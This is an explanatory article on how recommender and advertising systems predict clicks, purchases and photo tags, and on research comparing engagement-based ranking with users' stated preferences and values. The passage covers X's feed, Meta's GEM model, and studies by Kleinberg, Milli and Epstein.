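# Click prediction in recommender and advertising systems, and its effect on what people come to prefer

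## How systems learn to predict clicks, purchases and photo tags

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as posts, products or videos, to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. An advertising system does the same with paid messages and also sets a price for showing them. Most large systems of both kinds choose by predicting simple, recordable actions. They estimate how likely a person is to click on a headline, buy a pair of shoes or add a particular tag to a photograph, and rank items by those estimates.

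Clicks, purchases and photo tags are easy to record and extremely numerous, so engineers use them to train prediction systems. Critics claim that optimising for clicks changes what people prefer, narrows what they pay attention to, and reduces them to engagement metrics. Whether these claims hold depends on how a system works, especially what it predicts and how it uses the prediction.

### One page load

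X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed, the app's default screen. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code on 15 May 2026 describes how a request becomes a ranked page, and most large feeds follow the same broad stages.

When someone opens the X app, a server fetches that person's data, chiefly the accounts they follow and the posts they recently liked, replied to and shared. It then collects candidates, the posts that might go on the page, in a stage engineers call retrieval. Some candidates come from accounts the person follows, and the rest come from a search across everyone else's posts. This search has to be fairly crude because an elaborate model couldn't examine all those posts in the time available. One neural network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network turns each post into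 a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. For example, if the lists had only two numbers, a person at (0.8, 0.1) and a post at (0.9, 0.2) would give a total of 0.74, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) would give 0.17 and probably be dropped.

The server fills in details about each candidate, such as its text, its author and the length of any video. It discards duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from an account they have blocked or muted.

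A more compute-intensive model scores the remaining posts. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, adapted from Grok-1, a language model released by the company xAI. For each post, the transformer outputs the probabilities of actions such as a like, a reply or a click, and a formula combines them into one ranking score. The server then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, checks again for deleted, violent or spam posts, and sends the page.

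Each time the system shows a person a post or advertisement, it logs an impression. It also logs engagement, which is anything the person then does with the item that the system can record, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or watching for some seconds. Joining the two records produces a training example, which consists of features and a label. The features are all the information the system had when it chose the item, and the label is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. For click prediction, the label is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if they did not.

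Users send no signal when they don't click, so the system has to infer a 0 when no click arrives. Its designers have to choose how long it waits. Xinran He and colleagues at Facebook discussed this choice in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). A long wait delays the training data and uses more memory, while a short one records some real clicks as non-clicks.

The finished examples train the next version of the model, which picks the next round of impressions. This creates a feedback loop in which the posts the system shows influence what people do, and their behavior becomes its training data. Since labels come only from impressions, the log has none for the posts the system left out.

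### From the log to a probability

The share of impressions that end in a click is the click-through rate, or CTR, and a model's estimate of it for one person and one item is the predicted CTR. The classic way to produce that estimate is logistic regression. The model holds a weight for every feature, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

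p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted CTR, each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant that sets the starting level. Suppose b is −4.6, which by itself gives a probability of about 1%. If the person clicked on an advertisement for running shoes last week (weight 1.2) and it is evening (weight 0.4), then z is −3.0 and the predicted CTR is 4.7%.

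The weights come from training, which needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. The standard measure is log loss, which is −ln(p) if the person clicked and −ln(1 − p) if they did not. For an impression with a predicted CTR of 5%, a click gives a loss of −ln(0.05), or 3.00, and no click gives a loss of −ln(0.95), or 0.05. The penalty for the unexpected click is nearly sixty times the penalty for the expected non-click, a difference that makes sense when the losses are added up over many impressions. The following table adds them up for a hundred impressions with five clicks.

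| Prediction for every impression | Loss on one click | Loss on one non-click | Total over 5 clicks and 95 non-clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 19.9 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 | 29.2 |

Total log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true rate. Any higher or lower prediction increases the loss, which makes the measure useful for estimating probabilities.

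Training lowers the loss in small steps. After each example, the algorithm changes the weights of the features that were present in proportion to the label (1 for a click, 0 for no click) minus the prediction. At a predicted CTR of 5%, a click therefore raises those weights 19 times as much as a non-click lowers them (0.95 versus 0.05). If 5 of every 100 impressions are clicked, the increases and decreases cancel out and the weights stop drifting up or down.

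By the early 2010s, the large advertising companies used this method at great scale. *Ad Click Prediction* (2013), by H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google, describes a logistic regression that learned from a continuous stream of impressions and had to handle billions of possible features, most of them very rare words or combinations. The algorithm left a feature's weight at exactly zero unless there was good evidence in the data for changing it, which kept the model small enough to deploy.

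A year later, Xinran He and colleagues put a layer of decision trees in front of the logistic regression. The trees sorted each impression into categories (for instance, a frequent clicker seeing an advertisement that has done well so far), and the regression then assigned weights to those categories. The combination outperformed either component alone by more than 3%. The researchers also found that features recording the person's past behaviour or the advertisement's past performance predicted clicks far better than features of the moment, such as the time of day.

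He and colleagues compared models using normalised entropy, which is a model's average log loss divided by the log loss from predicting the overall average CTR for every impression. A value of 1 means the model predicts no better than that average, and lower values are better. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses this measure to report the quality of its advertising models.

### What a prediction is worth in an auction

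When advertisers bid an amount per click, as they often do, the platform earns nothing from an impression that nobody clicks. It therefore compares bids by expected value per impression, which is the bid multiplied by the predicted CTR. An advertisement with a bid of $2.00 per click and a predicted CTR of 1% is worth $0.020 per impression. It loses to one with a bid of $0.50 and a predicted CTR of 5%, which is worth $0.025. In the common second-price design, the winner pays just enough to keep its place, which here is $0.020 divided by 0.05, or $0.40 per click. Real auctions add other terms, such as a deduction for advertisements that people tend to hide.

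To choose the right winner, an advertising auction needs accurate click probabilities as well as the right ranking by clickability. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click and another bids $0.50, and their advertisements have click probabilities of 1% and 5%. The second advertisement is worth more per impression, at $0.025 against $0.020. If a faulty model adds one percentage point to both predictions, the ranking by clickability is still correct, but the first advertisement now appears to be worth $0.040 and the second only $0.030, so the first wins. If winners paid their full bids, the mistake would cost the platform $5,000 over a million impressions.

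The auction depends on calibrated predictions. A model is calibrated if people click on about 5% of the impressions to which it assigns 5%, about 1% of those to which it assigns 1%, and so on. Even inflating every prediction by the same factor can change which advertiser wins when some bid per click and others bid per impression. If all the predictions are doubled, the $0.50-per-click bid appears to be worth $0.050 per impression instead of its true $0.025. It would then beat an advertiser who offers a guaranteed $0.030 per impression. Calibration does not guarantee that a model is useful, because a model that assigns every impression the overall average click rate is right on average but cannot tell a good advertisement from a bad one.

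Non-clicks vastly outnumber clicks, so companies often train on all of the clicks and only a sample of the non-clicks, which can spoil the model's calibration. For example, if 10,000 impressions produce 100 clicks, a CTR of 1%, and a company keeps a tenth of the non-clicks, the training set holds 100 clicks and 990 non-clicks. A model fitted to it predicts a CTR of 9.2%. McMahan and colleagues corrected for this by giving the retained non-clicks proportionally more weight in training. Xinran He and colleagues instead converted the model's output p afterwards, using p / (p + (1 − p)/w), where w is the fraction of non-clicks kept. In the example, this converts 9.2% back to 1%. McMahan's team also fitted a separate correction on top of the model to remove any remaining systematic gap between predicted and observed rates.

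### Purchases

Most advertisers care about clicks only as a step towards what the industry calls a conversion, which is usually a purchase but can also be a sign-up or an app installation. The probability that an impression leads to a purchase through a click is the probability of the click multiplied by the probability of a purchase given the click. The formula is simple, but problems with the data make it hard to apply.

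Purchases are rare. If 2% of impressions lead to a click and 3% of clicks lead to a purchase, 10,000 impressions yield about 200 clicks and 6 purchases. Chance variation is around 7% for the clicks and 40% for the purchases, so an advertisement that sold four pairs of shoes may well be as good as one that sold eight. In its 2025 post introducing its current advertising model, Meta listed the sparseness of clicks and conversions among billions of daily interactions as one of the main challenges in building it.

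Purchases are also delayed. Someone may click on Monday and buy on Saturday, so a system that trains on Tuesday's log would wrongly label the click 0, for no purchase. If half of all purchases came within a day of the click and the system assigned labels after a day, it would underestimate purchase rates by half. If it waited a month, it would be learning about last month's products and prices. Olivier Chapelle, then at the advertising company Criteo, addressed this problem in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) by fitting two models together. One predicts whether a click will ever lead to a purchase, and the other predicts how long the purchase will take if it comes. A missing purchase then counts as very weak evidence of a 0 an hour after the click, but as strong evidence after three weeks.

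Optimising for clicks to get around these troubles often fails to bring purchases. For example, if 5% of people click one advertisement and 0.5% of those clickers buy, while 1% click another and 4% of those clickers buy, the first gets five times as many clicks. Yet over 100,000 impressions each, it makes 25 sales and the second makes 40. *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, by Brian Dalessandro and colleagues, compared proxies for purchases, meaning measurable quantities used in their place, across 58 real campaigns. Clicks were a poor proxy because the people who clicked did not resemble the people who bought. Visits to the brand's website were a much better one, whether or not they came through the advertisement. This evidence concerns display advertising, the banners around other content, and there is no reason to expect clicks to be as poor a proxy when someone clicks a search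 advertisement while looking for exactly that product.

### Photo tags

To train models to recognise what is in a picture, researchers traditionally paid people to label images one by one. Hundreds of millions of social network users were already doing something similar for free by adding hashtags to their photos. A photo tagged #beach is roughly equivalent to one labelled "beach".

In the 2015 paper *User Conditional Hashtag Prediction for Images*, Emily Denton and colleagues used Facebook posts to train a model that predicted an image's hashtags from the image and facts about the person posting it, such as age and gender. Including those facts improved the predictions considerably. One person might tag a photograph of a stadium with the name of the team, and another might tag the same photograph with the name of the city, so the model was learning what people write about a picture as much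 as what is in it.

Three years later, Dhruv Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*. They trained networks to predict hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images, then adapted them to ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. Their best network reached 85.4% accuracy, a record at the time. The loss was similar to the one for clicks, but the network divides a total probability of 1 among thousands of possible hashtags instead of predicting a single probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the share it gave to the tags the person used.

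Hashtags are noisy labels. Many, such as #love and #tbt, don't describe anything visible, and a missing tag means very little because nobody lists everything in a photo. Mahajan and colleagues replaced some tags at random and found that accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that a large amount of data can compensate for random errors. More data doesn't correct systematic errors, however. If people consistently tag what flatters them or what attracts followers, a model trained on more tags will only learn that habit more exactly.

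A site can also show a tag model's predictions to users as suggestions. It may suggest hashtags for a new photo, and for about a decade Facebook suggested the names of friends whose faces it recognised. When a user accepts a suggestion, the site logs it as a label. This label differs from a tag that someone typed unprompted, because the user chose it from the model's suggestions. Measuring how much the suggestions influence the choice requires an experiment.

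### Meta's advertising model

Current systems keep the basic design of a decade ago, predicting a probability for each impression and learning from a log, but their models are far larger. Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, went into service on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. Meta says it has trillions of parameters in the tables that store embeddings for users and items, and billions more in the rest of the network. Its tasks include predicting CTR and conversion rates. These tasks are unusually sensitive to rounding, so engineers cannot save computing power by running all the arithmetic at low precision, as they might with other models. This sensitivity is consistent with the needs of the ad auction, where a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can change the winner.

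GEM learns from both advertisements and ordinary posts. Its input includes fairly static facts, such as a person's age and location and the format of the advertisement, and a sequence of that person's past actions. The older approach compressed this history into a short summary before the main model could use it, while GEM keeps the full sequence, up to thousands of events, available throughout.

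A model of that size cannot process every advertisement from scratch in the fraction of a second before a page appears, so Meta divides the work between two models, as it described in a later post. An offline model processes a person's long history ahead of time, without reference to any particular advertisement, and stores the result as an embedding. When the person opens the app, a faster model combines the embedding with their latest actions and each candidate advertisement. It weights past behaviour by its relevance to the advertisement, so an old tent purchase can matter a good deal for a sleeping bag and hardly at all for a bank. Meta's engineers also found that a history that mixes views, clicks and conversions gives better predictions than one with a single type of action, which suggests that even a view without a click is informative.

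GEM is used mostly to train other models. Hundreds of smaller models select what to show on particular parts of Facebook and Instagram, and they train on GEM's predictions as well as the raw labels, a technique called distillation. Those predictions can be out of date by the time the smaller models use them, so a small extra component corrects them using the most recent recorded outcomes.

Meta reports that GEM raised conversions by 5% on Instagram and by 3% on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. The work on long histories, together with other improvements to the models, raised conversions by a cumulative 6% on Instagram and 3% on the Facebook feed, and clicks on Facebook advertisements by 3.5%. A further system for serving very large models, which Meta launched on Instagram late in 2025, added 3% to conversions and 5% to CTR among the users it targeted. These are relative gains,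 so a 5% rise turns a CTR of 1% into 1.05%. All the figures come from Meta, which gives no margins of error or description of the comparison groups. Their size is believable, since even small gains pay for a lot of hardware at Meta's scale. But the gains are measured in the same recorded actions that the models predict, so they don't show whether people were glad to see the advertisements.

### X's ranking formula

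A feed of ordinary posts has no bids, and something else has to make different actions comparable. X uses fixed weights, as it did when it was still Twitter. In 2023 it became the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University: estimate the probability of each action, multiply by the weight for that action, and add up the results. The 2026 version has the same form:

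ranking score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X's May documentation lists fifteen actions. People can like, reply to, repost, quote or share a post. They can click on it, open its author's profile, watch its video, enlarge its photo, linger over it or follow its author. They can also mark it as uninteresting, mute or block its author, or report it. Actions that signal rejection carry negative weights, so a post likely to get its author blocked ranks lower.

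The weights given to likes, replies and blocks can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −40. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.11. A provocative post with chances of 6%, 4% and 0.2% scores 0.18, so it ranks first. If the weight of a reply is lowered to 1, the scores become 0.07 and 0.02, and the pleasant post ranks first even though the model's predictions are unchanged. Calibration also matters. If the model overstates the chance of a reply but predicts likes accurately, the ranking shifts towards posts that provoke argument, although nobody chose that.

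X claims in its documentation to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature", but this refers only to the inputs. People still choose the weights in the final sum, as the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale pointed out in its review of the May code.

The number of actions in the sum depends on the release and on who is counting. The first version, of 20 January 2026, documented fifteen. PPC Land (2026) noted that it came without the values of the weights and without any advertising code, although Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised the advertising code. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, used the code rather than the documentation and found eighteen probabilities and one further metric in the version before May. For the May release, Machine Learning At Scale counted 22 weighted actions and dicemanorama (2026), a site that simulates the score,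 counted 19, while the official list stayed at fifteen. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*, an advice article and a weak source, puts the figure at 30 after later changes. The counts probably differ partly because some sources count variants of an action separately. Even so, it is fairly clear that X has been adding signals.

The May release contained more that outsiders could use, including a small trained model that lets anyone run retrieval and ranking from start to finish, and a module that places advertisements among the posts. Its documentation still gave no weights, and marketing sites have filled the gap with figures of doubtful origin. Researchers were unimpressed before the summer. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who called the published code "redacted".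 A much larger release followed in August. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, which draws on coverage by TechCrunch, reported that it included the parameters that weigh the signals. X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

In October 2026 Musk announced a further change to X's algorithm, focused on reading time. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* describes two new models. One is used for ranking and should predict more accurately how long a person will look at a post. The other is used for retrieval and looks for posts that the person is likely to read to the end. Time on a post was already among the fifteen actions in January, so the change refines an existing signal. X did not disclose how far the rollout had gone or how much the new predictions would count against likes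 and replies. Reading time may well capture some things that likes miss, such as a long explanation that people read but don't like, though people also read to the end of posts that infuriate them.

### In what sense the prediction is context-free

These models take context into account. Even the 2014 Facebook model used the time of day, and GEM uses thousands of a person's earlier actions. A model can make quite different predictions for two people who see the same advertisement at the same moment.

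A click label records that a person clicked, but not why. Suppose two people click on an advertisement for a baby monitor. One is expecting a child and has been comparing monitors all week, while the other tapped the ad by accident while scrolling. The log records a 1 in both cases, and the loss function treats both as equally correct answers. With a long enough history, the model may learn that the first person is much more likely to click again, but it learns this from further clicks and purchases, which are also recorded without reasons. Predicting more kinds of action, as X does, gives a fuller record of what people did, but even the "not interested" button doesn't record why someone was not interested. Measuring how accurately a model predicts an action therefore doesn't show how well that action reflects what the person wants.

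### Myopic and long-horizon optimisation

The methods so far all use supervised learning. The system fits a model to past examples with known labels, then shows whatever scores highest, without accounting for how today's choice affects tomorrow's data. Suppose one item has 100 clicks from 2,000 impressions and a new one has none from 10. A system that always shows the item with the higher estimated CTR may never show the new one again, even though an item with a true CTR of 8% would get no clicks in ten impressions about 43% of the time.

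Bandit algorithms deliberately show some items whose click rates are still uncertain, in order to learn about them. They are named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and the problem of a gambler who faces a row of machines with unknown odds and learns only about the one he plays. In Thompson sampling, a common version, the algorithm randomly draws a click rate for each item from the range that the evidence still leaves open, and shows the item with the highest draw. A new item therefore gets an occasional chance until there is enough data to judge it. This improves the system's later estimates, but the standard formulation does not account for changes in the person, because it assumes that showing an item has no effect on who turns up next or on what they will respond to.

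Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. It describes the person by a state, in practice some summary of their history, and allows each item shown to change that state. The algorithm then looks for the way of choosing items that brings the largest expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the response to the present item, r₁ the response to the next, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later responses count. With γ at 0 everything after the first term vanishes. That is myopic optimisation: the system chooses each item for its immediate predicted response and gives no credit for later ones. With γ close to 1 the system chooses items for the total response it expects over many future steps, which is long-horizon optimisation.

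A myopic system, which maximizes the chance of an immediate click, can choose differently from a long-horizon system, which maximizes expected clicks over many items. For example, a lurid headline might have a 10% chance of a click now but leave the person slightly fed up, with a 4% chance of clicking each of the next nine items. A duller but better article might have a 6% chance now and leave them with a 7% chance of clicking each of the next nine items. Counting all ten items equally, the headline brings 0.46 expected clicks and the article 0.69, so the myopic system would show the headline and the long-horizon system would show the article.

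A model that reads a long history does not necessarily predict far ahead. GEM reads thousands of past events, but a predicted CTR still concerns a single impression. X's published formula is myopic in the same way, because it adds up the likely responses to one post. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), by Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google, describes a YouTube system with a longer horizon, and Meta lists long-term value among the things it wants GEM to capture in future. A company can also get part of the benefit of a longer horizon from a myopic ranker by testing different weights on different groups of users for some weeks and keeping the set that brings people back most often.

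In the example, the long-horizon system makes the choice most people would approve of, but nothing in its objective ensures this. Any change in the person's state that raises later clicks increases the sum, and the sum would be the same if the 7% reflected a habit the person would rather not have.

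## What a click reveals about what a person wants

A recommender system can learn what people want from their clicks only if people click on what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. If a shopper takes apples when pears cost the same, an economist infers that she prefers apples to pears. Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer behaviour on this inference in 1938. The inference is useful because economists can observe purchases but not wants.

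If a shopper sees two fruits, knows what each is like and takes one, we can safely infer that she prefers it. These conditions hold less well in a feed. People usually see only a headline or the first second of a video before they choose, overlook much of the page, and decide almost at once. A click on a headline therefore shows, at most, that the person preferred opening the article to scrolling past it, given the little they knew. They may still have found the article worthless, and may not want more like it.

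### Clicks that mislead

The most familiar problem with treating clicks as evidence of what people want is that people often click on impulse. Someone opens an app to find out when a friend's party starts, sees a video of a hydraulic press crushing a bowling ball, and watches six more like it. If asked that morning, she would have said she didn't want to spend her time this way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the situation to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the guest had eaten that much salad, refilling the bowl would probably have been right, so the host can't tell from the amount eaten alone whether the guest wants more.

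Curiosity can lead people to click on something that turns out to be worthless. Readers click on a headline such as "The one food this actor refuses to touch" to learn which food it is, and would not need the article if the headline named it. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) describes a field experiment with 516,201 users of a video platform, in which recommendations that sparked curiosity added 0.71 minutes of viewing per recommendation, about a quarter of the length of an average video. Viewing time alone cannot distinguish videos that people were delighted to discover from videos that let them down.

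Anger makes people engage with things they would rather not see. A voter comes across a post by a politician she can't stand and writes a furious reply. If the ranking formula counts replies in a post's favour, her reply will cause the system to show her more posts of that kind.

People also click to check a claim. A man sees a headline saying his bank has frozen withdrawals, opens the story to find out if it is true, learns that it isn't and closes it. The log records his click on the false story, but not that he clicked because he wanted to know about his money.

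An item's position on the page also affects its clicks, since people can only click on what they notice. Suppose 90% of people notice the top post on a page and 30% notice the tenth. If 5% of those who notice the top post click on it, and 10% of those who notice the tenth do, their click-through rates are 4.5% and 3%. The top post gets more clicks even though people who notice it are half as likely to click. A recommendation can have a similar effect wherever it appears. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, uses a model in which a title gains a bonus from being recommended, so a viewer may watch it when she would otherwise have done something else.

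Engineers can correct for an item's position on the page because the log records it. They can shuffle the order on a small share of pages, measure how many clicks each position adds, and account for the difference when they train the model. The log doesn't record whether a person clicked out of curiosity, anger or suspicion, though later actions sometimes give a hint. A person who returns to the feed after three seconds probably didn't find what she hoped for.

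### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the potato-chip problem into a mathematical model. In it, a platform's managers want users to be as well off as possible, but can observe only what users do. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not greed.

In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, called system 1 and system 2. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the reflective self can react. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The paper calls p moreishness, the quality that makes people reach for one more chip, and it is unrelated to predicted CTR.

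The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until its interest ends, and nothing from items after that. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Every item also takes time the person could have spent on something else, so the value of that alternative, W, is subtracted for each one. Before opening the app, the reflective self estimates the net value of the whole visit, including the part it will not control, and stays away if that estimate is negative.

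A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to continue anyway, so it makes no difference which self is in charge. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the reflective self gains v − W on each. In the second phase it would like to leave but has to wait for an item that does not appeal to the impulsive self. The wait lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W for each one. Adding the two phases gives:

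expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The session gets longer if either q or p rises. A rise in q increases what the reflective self gains, as long as v is greater than W, but a rise in p reduces it. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which one rose.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.3 and q is 0.9, so interest lasts for ten items on average. The table starts with content that does not appeal to the impulsive self, then compares two ways the platform might lengthen the session.

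| Content | p | q | Expected items | Reflective self's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 2.0 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |

The platform records 13 items in both of the last two rows, although the user is better off than before in one and gains nothing from the visit in the other. If the platform then raised p to 0.8, the formula would give 14 items and a loss of 1. The reflective self would anticipate this loss and stop opening the app, so engagement would fall from 13 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They also prove that if the platform can change only p, the value that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no gain.

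Moreish content isn't always bad in this model, because a video that is hard to stop watching may also be better than the alternatives. Suppose each item's average value is 1.3 + 0.4p instead of 1.3. The reflective self then gains most at a p of 0.5, where the session lasts 11 items and the gain is 4. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.87, where they last 16.5 items and the gain is zero. A platform that increased engagement step by step would therefore help its users for a while and then begin to harm them, but its measurements would look equally good throughout.

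The model shows how engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes an answer to a philosophical question by treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who spends a Friday evening on silly videos after a hard week may be spending it well, and may be wrong to feel guilty about it on Saturday. The user's tastes never change in the model either, so it covers a platform that misreads preferences but not whether a platform can alter them.

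Because the reflective self decides whether to open an app, that decision is better evidence of what a person wants than the length of the visit. But a return visit shows only that the person expects to gain something. In the example, the person would return for a gain of 0.1 as well as for a gain of 3.9.

Researchers have tried to measure the second phase by asking people about regret. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), participants rated their regret about social media sessions over seven days, and the researchers then interviewed 16 of them about the sessions they regretted most and least. But people who believe they should regret scrolling may report regret they hardly felt.

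### What Twitter users said about their feeds

A more direct test is to show people what an engagement ranking picked for them and ask whether they want it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the participant followed. Each participant then judged both sets, so the researchers could compare the two within the same person. They mixed the tweets in random order to keep fatigue or mood from favouring either set.

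The survey measured stated preferences by asking, for every tweet, whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it when using Twitter. Overall, participants rated the engagement ranking's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, a very small difference relative to how widely the answers spread. But they rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

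Chronological order uses no information about people beyond whom they follow, so a ranking that relies on so much prediction should beat it by more than a tiny margin. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so it was clearly better by the standard of revealed preference. Judging by what people said, though, it was hardly better overall and worse on politics.

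The content of the tweets may explain this. Participants judged that the political tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, the ranking's selections were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier after reading them but also slightly happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured tweets that stir most kinds of feeling.

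Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the one Twitter had chosen. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see opinions they already hold.

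This part of the study was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so participants may have had few civil tweets from their political opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents, the new feed reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that stated-preference ranking reduced people's exposure to members of their own race or religion. People may favour their own ethnic group without thinking but favour their own party deliberately, in which case more reflection would not make a political feed more varied.

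The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the study captured their feeds only at particular moments. Still, the comparison between the two feeds is unusually well controlled for research done without the platform's help.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports another experiment, which compared recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Their clicks reflected what they enjoyed but not whether they thought it was worth their time. A company that hopes to charge for its service has a commercial reason to care whether users think their time was well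 spent.

### Likes and replies on X

Some kinds of engagement may reflect what people care about better than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers also trained a language model on human judgements and used it to identify the values that posts expressed.

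The researchers compared posts from accounts each participant followed with posts that X placed in that participant's For You feed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to be promoted. They then used a rank correlation to compare each participant's ranking of the values with the order in which X's algorithm promoted them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

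Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The algorithm's promotion of those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with participants' values. Participants had picked accounts that suited them, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts from those accounts that suited them less. The table below shows the correlations by party, along with those for participants' own actions in the next 24 hours.

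| Compared with participants' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion by the For You algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People in both parties liked and reposted content that matched their values. Replies were only weakly related to values, and their average was below zero only among Democrats. A replication again found a clear mismatch between promotion and values for Democrats (−0.20), but a slight match for Republicans (0.04). The evidence of a mismatch is therefore much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

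Press accounts of the finding differed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from the university's institute for artificial intelligence, said that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with than with content they find agreeable. The figures for likes and reposts contradict this. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quoted Epstein as saying the mismatch was in replies, which is much closer to the paper.

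Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but they could still have a large effect. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the total weight at that maximum weighting. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, and that X's algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts.

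This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. It was observational, so the researchers didn't change anyone's feed or stop anyone from replying. The figures on likes, reposts and replies come from 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were only about 65, which is very few for a comparison between two parties. Another explanation also fits the study's data. Posts that were popular across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that favours popular posts could produce the same gap even if Democrats never replied in anger.

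A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence that someone didn't want a post than the answers Milli and colleagues collected. Someone who values caring most may still want to read about tax law. The participants thought the feed matched their values better than it did. The correlation between their own values and those they believed X was promoting was 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans.

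The mismatch doesn't follow a simple division between selfish and public-spirited values either. In the 2026 data, X's algorithm favoured individualistic values on average, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had suggested engagement might. But the values it promoted most strongly, such as tradition, security and obedience to rules, belong to the collectivist half of Schwartz's scheme. Among individualistic values, it promoted those concerned with openness to change and demoted those concerned with status and success.

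X may have changed since the researchers collected their data. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in response to the 404 Media article that the algorithm had once favoured replies, but said it no longer did. He called the reply predictor the largest cause of ragebait, posts that attract attention by making people angry. According to Bier, X had recently increased the predictor's weight fifteenfold for posts by friends, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X reduced the problem while still optimising for engagement, by changing whose posts benefited from a likely reply.

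### The case for clicks

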